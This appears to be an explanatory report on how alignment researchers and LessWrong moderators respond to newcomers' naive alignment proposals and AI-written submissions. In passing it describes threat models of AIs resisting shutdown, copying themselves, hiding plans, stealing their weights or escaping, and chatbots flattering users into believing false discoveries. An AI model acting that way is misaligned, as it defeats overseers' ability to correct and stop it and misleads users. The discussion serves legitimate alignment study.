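# How established alignment researchers respond to naive proposals from newcomers

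## Newcomers' first ideas and four ways of answering them

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their developers or users intend. Most of the difficulty comes from the very capable systems. A developer can correct a weak system by watching for mistakes and retraining it, but that stops working if the system writes plans that no human can check, or if it behaves well only while someone is watching. A method that seems to work on today's models may therefore fail on later ones, and alignment researchers have developed many arguments about how particular methods would fail. A known objection is a published argument of this kind that the field treats as answering a whole class of proposals.

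Many people new to the alignment problem come up with a solution within days. In this report, a naive proposal is a solution suggested by someone who doesn't know the standard objections to it, though it may still be good. Established researchers, meaning people with a record of alignment work whose judgment others in the field take seriously, see many such proposals and disagree about how to answer them.

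A newcomer is anyone new to alignment research, including a student in a first machine learning course, a hobbyist with a day job, or a professor with decades of publications in another science. Researchers sometimes forget that newcomers can be experienced in other fields. A commenter on Akash's *7 traps that we think new alignment researchers often fall into*, a post of advice for beginners, complained that many alignment experts seem to assume every newcomer is in their early twenties and knows little about anything. The commenter admitted that people with established careers make their own mistake, which is to think that all would be well if only alignment researchers understood their pet field.

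Most of the publicly readable exchanges take place on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal discussion of alignment, and on its more selective companion, the Alignment Forum. Others take place in mentoring programmes, grant applications, emails and conferences, and leave little trace. In LessWrong's *Open Thread* (2023), a page for questions too small to need an article, one newcomer asked about their paper on an alignment method. It had had two readers so far, one of whom called it interesting and the other confusing. The newcomer supposed that the method was so simple that other people must already have considered and discarded it, and asked for earlier work, likely pitfalls and somewhere to submit the paper.

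### What newcomers propose

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has tried to list the usual first ideas. *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022) answers the question of why funders shouldn't support nearly everyone who wants to try alignment research, as a venture capitalist backs many start-ups in the hope of one hit. That strategy depends on the bets being independent, and Wentworth replied that they aren't, because most newcomers start with the same few ideas.

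By this account, the most common idea is to train an AI to help align AI. One model might interpret another's internals, point out problems in its plans, or help a human design a better one. Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning start with this kind of idea. Those less familiar with the standard arguments tend to suggest training an AI on human feedback, so that it learns to produce what people rate highly, or iterating until the problems go away.

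Newcomers who like theory, or who have a background in older kinds of AI, tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants from their behaviour. Some reinvent its cooperative variant, in which human and machine work towards a goal that only the human knows at the start. Wentworth's own first idea, in notes from about 2016, was one of these.

The standard objections are easy to state but harder to resolve. Human raters reward what looks good to them, including errors they can't see. Iteration fixes a failure only if someone notices it and is still able to fix it. A machine that infers what people want from their behavior has to recognize which of their actions are mistakes.

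The list rests on the impressions of one researcher, Wentworth, who labelled them "highly subjective and tentative" at the top of the post. Wentworth had most closely watched about a dozen trainees that summer in MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers. The 75% also covers a very wide category, since a tool for reading a network's internals and an automated critic have little in common except that both are AI.

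Nobody appears to have published a count since, but the material for one exists. LessWrong's moderators announced in *[New] Rejected Content Section* that they would make rejected first posts and comments public, usually with a reason. Someone could sort a few hundred of these by type of proposal. The count would cover only rejected submissions, but it would be better than a guess.

The mix has probably changed since then, because chatbots now help people develop their first ideas. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a LessWrong post, describes a growing number of people who wrongly believe they have made an important discovery with a language model, often in physics, mathematics or AI. The post gives no figures and doesn't discuss alignment separately.

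Researchers also disagree about whether the listed ideas should be called "bad". Evan Hubinger, another established alignment researcher, replied under Wentworth's post that the proposals for using AI to align AI were reasonable directions, and offered to steelman them (restate them in their strongest form). He thought they fell short as solutions because they were "entire research topics unto themselves". In the same comment section, Nicholas Kross, a newcomer, said the same of the ideas he had taken to a conference, where he was persuaded to study the problem first.

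Later events favour Hubinger's description. By 2022 OpenAI had trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. LessWrong's reference page *Scalable Oversight*, last edited in April 2026, describes the reliable supervision of AIs smarter than their supervisors as an ongoing research problem, and using groups of weaker AIs to supervise a stronger one as a common approach. A newcomer who proposes an AI critic today is unknowingly proposing something researchers already work on.

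### One proposal, four replies

The comments under Wentworth's post contain most of the responses a newcomer can expect. Wentworth calls the ideas bad in the title but hardly argues the point in the post. When a reader, Chris Leong, asked why, another member, Raemon, replied with a one-line link to a series of posts by Wentworth and admitted that many of its arguments were not written up very thoroughly. Hubinger offered a proper discussion.

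Suppose a software engineer proposes training a second AI to find faults in a very capable AI's plans, because nobody can check them all. The second AI would be trained on thousands of plans with known faults and rewarded for each fault it finds. Only plans in which it finds nothing wrong would be carried out. The four replies below all answer this proposal, so that their styles can be compared fairly. The replies are invented for illustration, and the times attached to them are guesses.

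A short dismissal says that an idea fails, or that people have considered it before, and gives little or no reason:

> This comes up a lot. It just moves the problem to the second AI.

That reply takes ten seconds to write. The engineer learns that the idea is old and, with some thought, can work out the objection that people who can't check the first AI may not be able to check the critic either. But the engineer can't tell from the reply whether the objection is fatal or just the next problem to work on. An engineer who already suspects that the field is closed to outsiders may not think the reply through at all.

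With a link, the replier borrows an argument that somebody else has written out:

> Have a look at *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* It deals with this whole family of ideas.

Wentworth's post argues that handing the work to an AI goes wrong where the person handing it over understands too little. In one example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action the model has just proposed. The model merely continues the text the way such text usually continues on the internet. A colleague with tools for reading the model's internals confirms that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and the boss concludes that the answer can be trusted, even though it is worthless.

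This is a much better lesson than the dismissal offers, and the reply takes perhaps a minute because Wentworth already spent hours on the post. But the engineer has to work out alone how the lesson applies to the proposal. The proposed critic might likewise produce text that only resembles criticism, and its owners might take a clean report to mean that a plan is safe. An engineer who misses the connection can object, with some justification, that the proposal was about finding faults and the linked post is about delegating research.

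Engagement means working through the particular proposal, often after a steelman:

> I like that people only have to judge one complaint at a time. "Step 6 deletes the backups" is far easier to check than a forty-step plan. But I worry about the case where the critic finds nothing. You can't tell whether the plan is fine or the critic missed something, especially with kinds of fault that weren't in your training set. You could measure this on a small scale by taking fifty answers to real questions, planting a fault in half of them, and seeing whether people catch more of the faults with the critic's notes than without. Then you could try a kind of fault the critic never trained on. What results would you expect?

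The engineer now knows which part of the idea is sound and where it is likely to break, and has an experiment to run at the weekend. The alignment researcher Jan Leike recommended this kind of experiment in the workshop talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He suggested taking a real request and a real answer, then changing the answer by fixing a problem in it or, more easily, by introducing one. He told the audience that this was the one idea to take away from the talk if they took away only one.

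Engagement takes half an hour of an established researcher's time, and more if the engineer writes back, which a good reply encourages. But it is the only one of the four styles in which the researcher is likely to notice something new in the proposal, since the others don't require a close reading.

An FAQ entry exists before the engineer asks:

> *Can one AI check another?* It can, to some extent. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and AI critics are one form of it. It is hard to show that a checker would still work on systems more capable than the people testing it. Some people also think the research does more to make AI capable than to make it safe. Beginners can start with the reading list below.

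Both difficulties come from a real entry, *What is scalable oversight?*, on AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about AI safety. The name may be the most useful thing in such an entry. By searching for "scalable oversight", the engineer can find the papers, the people and the open problems, and can see that researchers take the idea seriously. The entry doesn't address what is particular to the engineer's version. Its author spends an afternoon writing it and some time later keeping it current, but each further reader adds no work. It can also reach people who would never have dared to post.

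### Tone, silence and the moderator's job

The length of a reply is a poor guide to how courteous it is. Adding "I started here too" makes the short dismissal friendly without adding any argument. A thousand-word reply can go through a proposal line by line and still be rude, for example by ending with the question of whether its author has read anything. eggsyntax's post is long and its message is unwelcome, but it assures readers that they aren't stupid for being fooled and gives them steps for testing their idea. Even so, the commenter Charlie Steiner thought its standards for what counts as science were unrealistic and could feel like a bludgeon to those readers.

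Evidence about tone therefore needs to be separated from evidence about content. If a study compares a curt insult with a patient explanation and finds that people prefer the explanation, the result doesn't show how they would have responded to a curt but kind reply, because the two replies differed in both tone and content.

Many newcomers get no reply. eggsyntax wrote for people puzzled that the experts they had contacted weren't answering. A scientist from another discipline, who described themselves as relatively senior, commented under Wentworth's post that they wanted to work on alignment but could find no opening at their level, even though the community says it values diverse perspectives. This evidence is anecdotal, and no one knows how common silence is. It still matters as a baseline, because a busy researcher who decides against a long reply may well send nothing.

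A researcher who answers a proposal judges whether the idea would work, while a forum moderator judges whether the post deserves readers' attention. A moderator may therefore reject a correct idea because the post is muddled, or accept a mistaken one because the argument is interesting. LessWrong's moderators also screen newcomers' posts, deciding before publication whether they appear; *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that staff review every new user's first submission. Moderators aren't obliged to refute the ideas they reject, and a rejection from them isn't evidence that a researcher found a flaw. But to a newcomer, a moderator's form message and a well-known researcher's one-line put-down can both look like the field's verdict.

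The best style of reply depends on its effects, and three matter most. The first is retention, the share of newcomers still contributing after a stated time. The second is what outsiders conclude about the field when they read these exchanges. These outsiders include people who will never post but may fund, report on or regulate the work. The third is how often a reply leads to a false rejection, in which the field turns away a worthwhile contribution. Researchers have to weigh that against false acceptance, in which they let through a contribution that wastes readers' time.

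## The case for short dismissals and screening

Defenders of short dismissals argue first that experts have little time. A careful reply to the software engineer with the AI critic takes half an hour, and the next newcomer will probably propose something similar. LessWrong's moderators made this point in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023), published as many people interested in AI were arriving at the forum. In a draft FAQ beneath the post, they wrote that they would ideally talk through the merits of each newcomer's work, but submissions were growing too fast. One moderator described a site where every day a few dozen people who started thinking about AI two weeks ago turn up to ask "why not just X?"

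A moderator also drafted stock answers to common proposals. The answer to building an AI that doesn't do anything was that it would be a very expensive rock, and that other people would go on building AIs that do things. The answer to having an AI do something that sounds helpful in English was that nobody knows how to aim an AI at exactly what a sentence means, and that the sentence hides many assumptions. These answers take seconds to read and still give a reason. But a newcomer who got only the one-line version would miss the moderator's added note that the researcher Mark Xu seemed to disagree with something close to the second answer, so the matter might not be settled.

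The same moderator wanted newcomers to spend some of their own time before asking for anyone else's. The moderator suggested about 16 hours of background reading, then four hours of serious thought about one unanswered sub-question, then a write-up, and was "basically happy to filter out" people with confused ideas who wouldn't put in those 20 hours.

Funders can reject a newcomer's idea and still support the newcomer. In a 2022 comment on Wentworth's post, David Manheim said that almost anyone promising and willing to learn could already get a few months' funding to study alignment. He added that people who only wanted to pursue one of the ideas on Wentworth's list would need a really great argument to get funded. Another commenter asked how he decided who was promising.

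### Must a plan be guaranteed to work?

The shortage of time justifies quick dismissals only if they are usually right. In the most upvoted comment under Wentworth's post, the reader moridinamael doubted that they were. The comment suggested that researchers might be rejecting ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when they should reject only those guaranteed to fail. Perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work, in which case the field would end up with many underdeveloped ideas, each abandoned as soon as somebody found one way it could fail.

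Wentworth accepted that this could happen in principle but thought people were misreading the objections. In his view, "your plan fails in case X" usually means that X is an example of a broad class of failures the plan has no defence against, not just that the plan isn't guaranteed to work. Very capable AI is a new domain, and new domains always bring surprises. "A strategy which fails the moment any surprise comes along is going to fail," Wentworth wrote. A plan can be robust enough to survive surprises without being guaranteed to work.

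In the AI critic example, a researcher might object that the critic could approve a plan that involves bribing a supplier, because none of its training examples included bribery. The engineer might reply that bribery is unlikely and that a few examples of it would fix the problem. Wentworth regards this kind of reply as a common newcomer's mistake. Bribery was only an illustration, and the critic may also miss every other fault that its trainers didn't think of.

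Wentworth's second explanation for moridinamael's impression was that people often say nobody knows whether something will work when there is plenty of evidence about very similar things. That evidence is scattered through ordinary experience and is harder to explain than the result of a formal experiment, so listeners mistake an argument that is hard to explain for one that is uncertain. If so, a one-line dismissal may be based on years of good evidence, but a newcomer can't distinguish it from one that isn't.

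Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thought this was where researchers go wrong. Pope argued that reasoning correctly without experiments is very difficult, and that the field is too quick to dismiss potentially useful ideas, often for the wrong reasons. Pope gave the example of training an AI by rewarding it for making you smile, which hardly anyone would defend. Pope called the idea terrible and thought it would probably fail, but had never seen a clear, mechanistic explanation of why it had to fail.

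Wentworth answered that nobody would ever prove such a thing beyond doubt, because alignment has no settled methods for proving that a plan fails or that it works. He argued that this hardly matters for deciding what to do. If an idea looks unlikely to work, "the EV-maximizing move is to dismiss it and move on", where EV is expected value, the probability-weighted average payoff. One or two people might work on an unlikely idea so that the field's approaches don't all fail together, but everyone else should ignore it, especially once those one or two are working on it.

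Neither Pope nor Wentworth would bet on the smiling AI, but they disagree about how far to trust a researcher's informal estimate that an idea is unlikely to work. Both know the field, but their exchange contains no evidence about how often dismissals are right. Neither offered a list of past dismissals and how each idea turned out, which would help settle the disagreement.

Wentworth's robustness argument is sound, even though a world full of surprises should also surprise the people who predict failure, because a plan has to survive every serious surprise and a single fatal one is enough to prove them right. But the argument depends entirely on how widely a failure generalises, and a short dismissal usually leaves that out. An engineer who is told "It just moves the problem to the second AI" gets an example of a failure without the reason to think it is one of many.

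The expected-value argument is a good reason for a researcher not to work on an idea, but a much weaker reason to tell its author that it fails. Writing "I don't expect this to work, so I'm not going to look into it" takes about as long as saying the idea fails, and is more accurate. Under Wentworth's exception, one or two people should look harder at an unlikely idea. Nobody assigns those people, and a newcomer who already cares about the idea is an obvious candidate.

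Radford Neal, another commenter, worried that repeated dismissals would get newcomers used to accepting a mentor's objections. Neal imagined a newcomer suggesting ideas and hearing why each one won't work, until the newcomer finds an idea nobody has thought of. But Neal thought the field might instead need someone who notices that a standard objection is wrong, which a newcomer used to accepting objections is unlikely to do. Neal also thought it easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in the room. Wentworth replied that this wasn't the proposal. Wentworth argues for dismissing unlikely ideas but mostly avoids doing so with trainees, giving them very little feedback on their ideas so that they don't get into the habit of deferring. Instead, Wentworth wants them to find the holes in their own plans with a group of peers.

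### Where LessWrong sets the bar

A researcher can ignore a proposal, but a moderator has to decide whether it appears. LessWrong is the best-documented case of such screening in alignment, because its staff have argued about their rules in public since the influx of 2023. At the time they were debating among themselves whether the site's traffic would double or grow fivefold by the end of the year. That April Ruby, one of the moderators, published a rough scale of the standards they might enforce:

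| Level | What a contribution must be |
|---|---|
| 7 | The work of the very top researchers |
| 6 | The work of aspiring researchers and other seriously engaged people |
| 5 | Apparently novel and interesting |
| 4 | Beyond introductory ("101-level") questions |
| 3 | Not too wrong or confused |
| 2 | Reasonably well written, or at least earnest |
| 1 | Written by a human |
| 0 | Anything, including spam |

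Until then the moderators had approved everything from level 2 upwards, often downvoting bad posts as they let them in. Ruby now expected to set the minimum between 2.5 and 4. A minimum of 4 would exclude most naive proposals almost by definition, since "101-level" meant remarks people don't make once they have read the standard introductions. Ruby considered rejecting all such material but didn't like to ban it completely, and preferred to send the people who wrote it to threads for beginners.

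Ruby bases the argument for moving the bar on moderators' limited skill at telling good submissions from bad. At any given level of skill, a stricter bar reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Where to set the bar depends on how many newcomers arrive. A few weak posts do little harm to a busy site, but if ten times as many new users came, weak posts could drown out the good conversation, and the site might have to tolerate many false rejections to prevent that.

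This makes sense if the number of submissions grows while readers' time doesn't, because each extra weak post then takes attention from something better. But good newcomers arrive in larger numbers too, so with ten times the volume and the same bar, moderators would already be turning away ten times as many good posts by mistake. A stricter bar would turn away even more. Ruby's case therefore depends on the harm from weak posts growing faster than the number of posts. That is plausible for a forum, where good writers leave if the conversation gets worse, but Ruby had no measurements to show it.

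Voting could do some of this screening, and in the past it did. But the moderators complain that a post with a score of minus 20 has already wasted many people's time and still appears in search results and elsewhere on the site. They argue that screening is also kinder to the author, who gets a message from staff instead of downvotes. Ruby admitted that screening may delay a newcomer's first comment until after the conversation has ended.

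In April 2023 Raemon, another moderator, reported that the team had checked every new comment for a couple of weeks and had rejected about nine a day. Only two or three a day from newish users met the bar, which would mean that roughly four out of five newcomers' comments failed. The team was also rejecting a few posts a day. These are one moderator's rough counts from a short period, and they cover every subject on the site. A notice warning new users about the high standards had been up for a week and hadn't obviously reduced the number of submissions.

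### What a rejection tells the author

Moderators tick standard reasons on a list, and the author receives a longer explanation of each. *[New] Rejected Content Section* reproduces seven of them. The one for "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content" says that the bar is now high because so many new users want to discuss AI. It says the post should have reasoned well, made a new point, brought new evidence or built on earlier discussion, and it links to introductory reading. "Not addressing relevant prior discussion" covers posts that ignore what much of the audience already knows or attack a position without linking to anyone who holds it. Staff often write a more specific message too.

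None of the seven reasons is a judgment that a proposal wouldn't work, although "Confusion / muddled reasoning" comes close. One covers posts that were so long and opened so unclearly that the moderator couldn't tell whether they suited the site.

Readers questioned the demand that newcomers show familiarity with earlier discussion. Under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, one said that someone with a new and good argument shouldn't have to acknowledge what others had written. Someone asked in reply how the author could know the argument was new, and why readers should assume it was when the arguments in dozens of similar posts weren't. Another reader, responding to Ruby's scale, pointed out that asking about the basics, not knowing them and criticising them are different things, and that criticism from someone who knows them is very valuable. A moderator strongly agreed. The template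 doesn't make that distinction, so whether it gets made depends on whoever reads the post.

Portia, a LessWrong user who also works in academia, objected more sharply. She wrote that LessWrong's members complain that universities and companies ignore them because they lack degrees and peer-reviewed papers, yet they keep out newcomers who haven't read LessWrong's classic posts. She added that those newcomers often know other relevant things, and that the classic posts are long, scattered and sometimes out of date. Other users disputed that members cared so much about academic recognition, and Portia apologised for her tone. The moderators replied that explaining the basics is fine while newcomers are few, but becomes impractical when they threaten to outnumber everyone else.

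The reply is a good defence of having a bar, but it doesn't answer Portia's complaint about what the bar measures. Somebody who has read the site's core texts, which run to more than half a million words, has shown patience and interest, but an expert from another field may have a better idea without having read any of them. The moderators partly recognise this, since they said they didn't want to make all of that reading compulsory and that some people can say sensible things after reading very little.

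### Who checks the moderators

Ruby expected to make mistakes, and said that other people had already caught some. The public list of rejected posts exists partly to help people catch more. In *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the moderators invited readers to search it for good work they had rejected, and to raise cases privately, in the monthly open thread or in a post of their own. They didn't promise to change their minds, and in the draft FAQ they had warned rejected authors that appeals might not get an answer.

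One early reader of the public list of rejected posts found it painful to read but came away with more respect for the staff. It included an article in Chinese, a video message to the alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and a post by somebody who heard voices at night. The reader was more interested in two larger groups, fiction and beginners' questions, and would welcome either once a month but not every day. This is some evidence that the moderators weren't simply rejecting opinions they disliked, though it is one regular member's impression, and regular members tend to share the moderators' taste. The list is also only a check on moderators if people read it, and fewer people will search it for good posts if most entries are bad.

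A commenter proposed a better test in a discussion of another tool, limits on how often new users could comment. The moderators would take people who had joined in the previous three or four years and become good contributors, and check whether a proposed rule would have blocked their first comments. If it would have blocked more than a very few, the site shouldn't adopt it. The same test would work for screening first posts, using the first posts of people who later became regulars. It would miss people who gave up after a rejection, but it would measure at least one kind of error. LessWrong doesn't seem to have published such a test.

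### AI-written theories of alignment

By 2025 people who wrongly believed they had made a discovery with a chatbot had become a problem for the moderators. Many submitted theories the chatbot had written up, often about an AI that had supposedly woken up or a new framework for alignment. In July Raemon, in *Raemon's Shortform*, estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about discovering an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table then showed about 8 a day for the previous month, up from an average that was once below 1. Comments accounted for about 80 more over the month. A commenter's figure of 20 to 30 posts a day therefore looks too high. But the team was processing about 30 new users each morning, and Raemon's impression was that it rejected over half, and probably over three-quarters, for AI-written "slop".

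The chatbots may have been sending people to LessWrong. After Raemon raised the problem, a reader spent 20 minutes asking several of them where to post this sort of work, and all of them included the site in their suggestions.

Raemon asked for a post that would talk such authors out of their mistake, which led to *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025). The post explains that training on human feedback has made chatbots very good at predicting what a particular user would like. If a user seems to want to be a serious researcher, the chatbot encourages them as a serious researcher's assistant would in a film, whether or not their idea is any good.

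*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* argues that a paper written with a chatbot reads the same whether its idea is valuable or worthless. Experienced readers have seen dozens of worthless ones, so they stop when they recognise the style. Explaining how carefully you used the AI doesn't help, because many of the bad papers include similar explanations. Its advice is to write without any AI help, start with a version a few sentences long, and try it on other people.

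LessWrong's rules were already strict for beginners. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text. Established users could submit it if they vouched for all of it, avoided the typical chatbot style and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. The moderators later admitted that the style clause had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

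*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) replaced these rules in March. Authors may now include AI-written text in posts if they put it in a labelled block. The label must also cover human writing that an AI has substantially revised, and AI writing that a human has edited. Light AI editing needs no label, and neither do facts, examples or arguments that the author found with an AI's help and put into their own words. Software scores the unlabelled text and rejects any post that scores above a threshold, which the moderators said they would lower. This check now applies to established users as well. A newcomer's post is still unlikely to be approved if it is mostly labelled AI text.

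The moderators' main reason is that readers treat writing as testimony. If an author claims to be confident of something, a reader can ask why, but the question is pointless if a chatbot chose the words and the author doesn't believe them. One moderator cared more about the promise that someone thought each sentence was worth a reader's time.

Neel Nanda, an established researcher who studies the internal workings of AI models, objected that the rule lumped together very different ways of using AI. Nanda dictates a full rough draft, has a model tidy it in the style of earlier posts, and then edits the result. Under the rule, several of Nanda's popular posts seemed to need a label that many readers would take as advice to skip them. Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a piece as much as if they had written every word. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, replied that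 he didn't trust people to judge this correctly, and that even highly rated users got it wrong too often. But he and a colleague were happy with the posts Nanda had linked to, all of which scored zero on the site's detector.

That was a sensible outcome for Nanda. It also shows how much the rule depends on the moderators' judgment of the finished text. Habryka offered to check borderline cases before publication for authors who asked, but this will mostly help people who know about the offer.

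### Does screening for AI prose also screen out ideas?

Screening must sometimes turn away good ideas, because moderators can reject a post for its prose without assessing the idea. In one rejected post, *created a new ethical framework*, an 18-year-old engineering student wrote that the ideas were their own and that AIs had done the writing. The notice at the top gives the reason as AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted work, not a flaw in the framework. Rejecting this post was little loss, since its main evidence was that the framework had survived "stress tests" by three chatbots. But a student with a good idea who also had AIs do the writing would have got the same notice. In March 2026 a commenter searched the public log and found that moderators had made only about a dozen rejections for AI writing by hand in the previous six months. Software had made the great majority.

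Richard, a newcomer, objected to this in *A letter to the Editor* (2026). He was content for moderators to reject blatant cases, or anything the detector rated 95% likely to be AI-written. But he thought an informative or thought-provoking piece should get through even if an AI had helped write it, and asked for "quality control, not a purity test". Someone replied that in practice the policy was more about quality than who had written the words.

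The moderators' best answer is that the author can try again. A researcher who dismisses an idea gives the author nothing to fix, but an author rejected for AI prose can rewrite the idea in a page of plain English. One who can't probably doesn't understand the idea well enough to defend it. The idea is lost only if its author gives up, so the harm the policy does depends heavily on how newcomers take rejection.

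Rewriting is harder for some people than for others. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* advises people who write in a second language against AI translation, because LessWrong's readers mind broken English less than chatbot English. That may be true, but someone who can't write English at all has no good way to take part. Under the 2025 policy, a user who relied heavily on the chatbot Claude to put thoughts into normal language compared two of their own comments in the same discussion. The one written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes and the unaided one had 1. Two comments prove very little, but AI help can make a person easier to understand.

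In 2026 Dagon, a commenter under Raemon's notes on moderation, argued that a filter for AI writing measured the wrong thing. Dagon also posted an AI-written version of the argument, which had taken about a tenth as long to write as the original. Raemon and another reader found it emptier. After rereading it closely, Dagon agreed and concluded that "is it substantially AI" was an acceptable stand-in for "is it low-quality", though probably not for long.

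The policy's main weakness is Dagon's last point, that prose is a useful signal only while AI-written posts are mostly bad and moderators can recognise them. A commenter on the 2025 policy was confident that many new submissions were AI-written, but already found them much harder to spot than a month or two before. If that trend continues, the filter will catch careless authors and honest ones, such as the student who disclosed the AI's part, and miss those who hide their use of AI well.

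The submissions have changed too. About eight months after the first complaint, Raemon reported fewer submissions about awakened chatbots and more from people who had spent months with a chatbot on plausible-looking experiments, such as switching off parts of a model to see what changed. They often said they weren't experts but had made a good-faith effort to check their work, and they rarely explained why the experiment should be interesting. In a couple of cases the moderators disagreed about whether the work was legitimate, which is hard to settle without studying the experiment.

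## The case for links to known objections, FAQs and question threads

A link gives a newcomer the reason that a short dismissal leaves out, and takes hardly longer to send. More importantly, an answer that thousands of people will read is worth writing with far more care than a reply to one person. Because the answer is public, readers can point out its mistakes, and a correction reaches everyone who comes later. A newcomer who finds the answer alone also avoids the embarrassment of hearing from a stranger that their idea doesn't work.

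Someone who replies to a proposal with a link to a known objection is also claiming that the objection applies to that proposal. Readers of an FAQ have to judge this for themselves. Most problems with links come from sending an objection that doesn't apply.

### How one objection covers many proposals

AISafety.info's *Aren't there easy solutions to AI alignment?* lists eight ideas that begin "Why can't we just". They include telling the AI to be friendly, not building it a body, using a more powerful AI to control a dangerous one, and turning the AI off if it misbehaves. The entry gives five common ways for such ideas to fail. Some work only if human observers are smarter than the AI, and some sound sensible in ordinary language but are too vague to use. Others solve only part of the problem, break down in situations unlike the training data, or might work eventually but not on the first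 try.

The off switch shows how much a single argument can cover. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off* starts with a parent who doesn't value their own life but would still resist a killer, because a dead parent can't protect a child. Similarly, whatever its goal, an AI will usually achieve less of it if somebody switches the AI off. It therefore has a reason to prevent that, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere or hiding its intentions.

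This argument applies however the switch works, whether it's a power cable, a timer or a password that humans must renew every morning, so designing a better switch doesn't answer it. The argument depends on the AI having goals that shutdown would frustrate, knowing about the switch and being able to interfere. A newcomer can answer the objection by showing that one of these conditions doesn't hold for their proposal.

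The obvious repair, giving the AI a reason to accept shutdown, can also give it a reason to control the button. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an AI with one goal while the button is unpressed and a different goal, such as shutting itself down, once somebody presses it. The AI has a reason to keep people away from the button if it expects to do better under the first goal, and a reason to get the button pressed if it expects to do better under the second. Even if a designer balanced the two exactly, the AI would have no reason to keep the button working.

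Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with human attempts to correct it. According to AISafety.info's entry, it isn't clear how to make a goal-directed AI corrigible even in simple cases.

### Three texts that people link to

Nobody seems to have counted which objections researchers link to most. Two well-known texts work quite differently from each other. LessWrong's *AI Questions Open Threads* has 715 comments and a listed reading time of 30 minutes. *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published in June 2022, gives more than 40 numbered reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as people. Giving the number of the relevant item helps a newcomer, who would otherwise have to guess which one applies.

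Wentworth's "Why Not Just" series covers different kinds of idea in separate posts, including one on outsourcing alignment research to an AI. This makes it easier to match a link to a newcomer's proposal, though the replier still has to pick the right post.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about very capable AI, took a third approach by applying one objection to about ten plans, most of them from established researchers. The objection is that an AI's abilities may suddenly start to carry over into many new areas while its good behaviour doesn't. Soares calls this the sharp left turn and compares it to humans, whom evolution shaped to have descendants, becoming clever enough to invent birth control.

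One plan was to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI aimed even at making as much diamond as possible. Truth is much harder to specify than diamond, which is just carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. The plan therefore assumes that somebody has already solved the hard part.

Another plan resembles the AI critic from the earlier example. Developers would train a second system alongside the first to reveal what the first one knows, including any intention to deceive, and then train the bad behaviour away. Soares objected that further training might not fix the AI if its latest abilities didn't come from training. He also thought the second system might stop understanding the first once the first began to think in new concepts. If the second system did keep up, it would itself be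 a very capable AI, and somebody would have to make sure it stayed honest.

### When the objection doesn't fit

Suppose a researcher sends that post to the engineer with the AI critic. The worry about keeping up applies to the engineer's proposal, but the worry about further training doesn't, because the critic blocks bad plans and never retrains anything. An engineer who notices the mismatch first may conclude that the researcher didn't read the proposal. The researcher could prevent this by adding one sentence saying which part of the post applies.

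Soares warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans and "rounding them to stupider versions of themselves", even though he had discussed several of them in person with the people who proposed them. A stranger's two-paragraph proposal is even easier to mistake for a familiar idea.

A known objection can also fail to address a proposal that tries to avoid a problem instead of solving it. Eric Drexler's plan was to divide work among narrow AI services, none of which would have goals of its own. The objection that he hasn't solved the sharp left turn doesn't address this plan, because the plan is to avoid building the kind of AI that would take one. Soares recognised this and replied separately that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain the whole alignment problem.

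Even the off-switch proposal has several standard objections. AISafety.info's objection concerns the AI's motive. MIRI's *Can we just pull the plug?* focuses more on companies and timing. It argues that today's strongest AIs run in corporate data centres, and that companies don't like to turn off a source of revenue. These companies have already seen AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) and found reasons to dismiss each incident. The article adds that a smarter AI would hide its plans until it had escaped. A third reply is that a developer who has to keep pressing the switch gets no useful work out of the AI, while other people go on building theirs.

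A newcomer who proposes a law forcing companies to shut down suspicious models has addressed the objection about revenue, but not those about the AI's motive or its ability to hide. Someone who replies with only one of the three could easily choose the one the proposal already addresses.

A newcomer who gets a link without comment might also reasonably take a disputed claim for an established result. For example, Soares's objection assumes that a sharp left turn is likely, but his own post includes an imaginary exchange with researchers who think he is overconfident about this and suggest that a little cleverness during training might be enough. Soares says he has considered many such ideas and expects them to fail, but he also invites people to surprise him.

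A similar exchange took place in a question thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, which shares many members with LessWrong. Someone asked why alignment researchers think that aligning an AI with one person is most of the work, when billions of people want different things. One reply called this view a straightforward inference for anyone who understands the alignment literature. The questioner answered that they were moderately familiar with the literature but disagreed with some of its assumptions, a disagreement that more reading wouldn't have settled.

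### Two old answers in 2026

Some objections were stronger before language models. AISafety.info's *Could we tell the AI to do what's morally right?* lists three difficulties: people disagree about what is right, "morally right" is hard to define in a way that programmers can encode, and nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal safely and reliably.

The second difficulty is much less convincing now, because language models learn from text how people use moral words without anyone encoding a definition. In the blogger dynomight's updated version of the argument, a capable AI will understand human values without much trouble, and the hard part is making it want to act on them. dynomight allows that strange new situations might still cause misunderstandings. The third difficulty therefore still holds, but a newcomer who has discussed ethics with a chatbot will notice that the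 second is weak and may stop trusting the third.

The off-switch answer has held up better. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies are building ways to stop AI in an emergency, but no single off switch exists. They can turn off individual servers, but very powerful systems run across many computers. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

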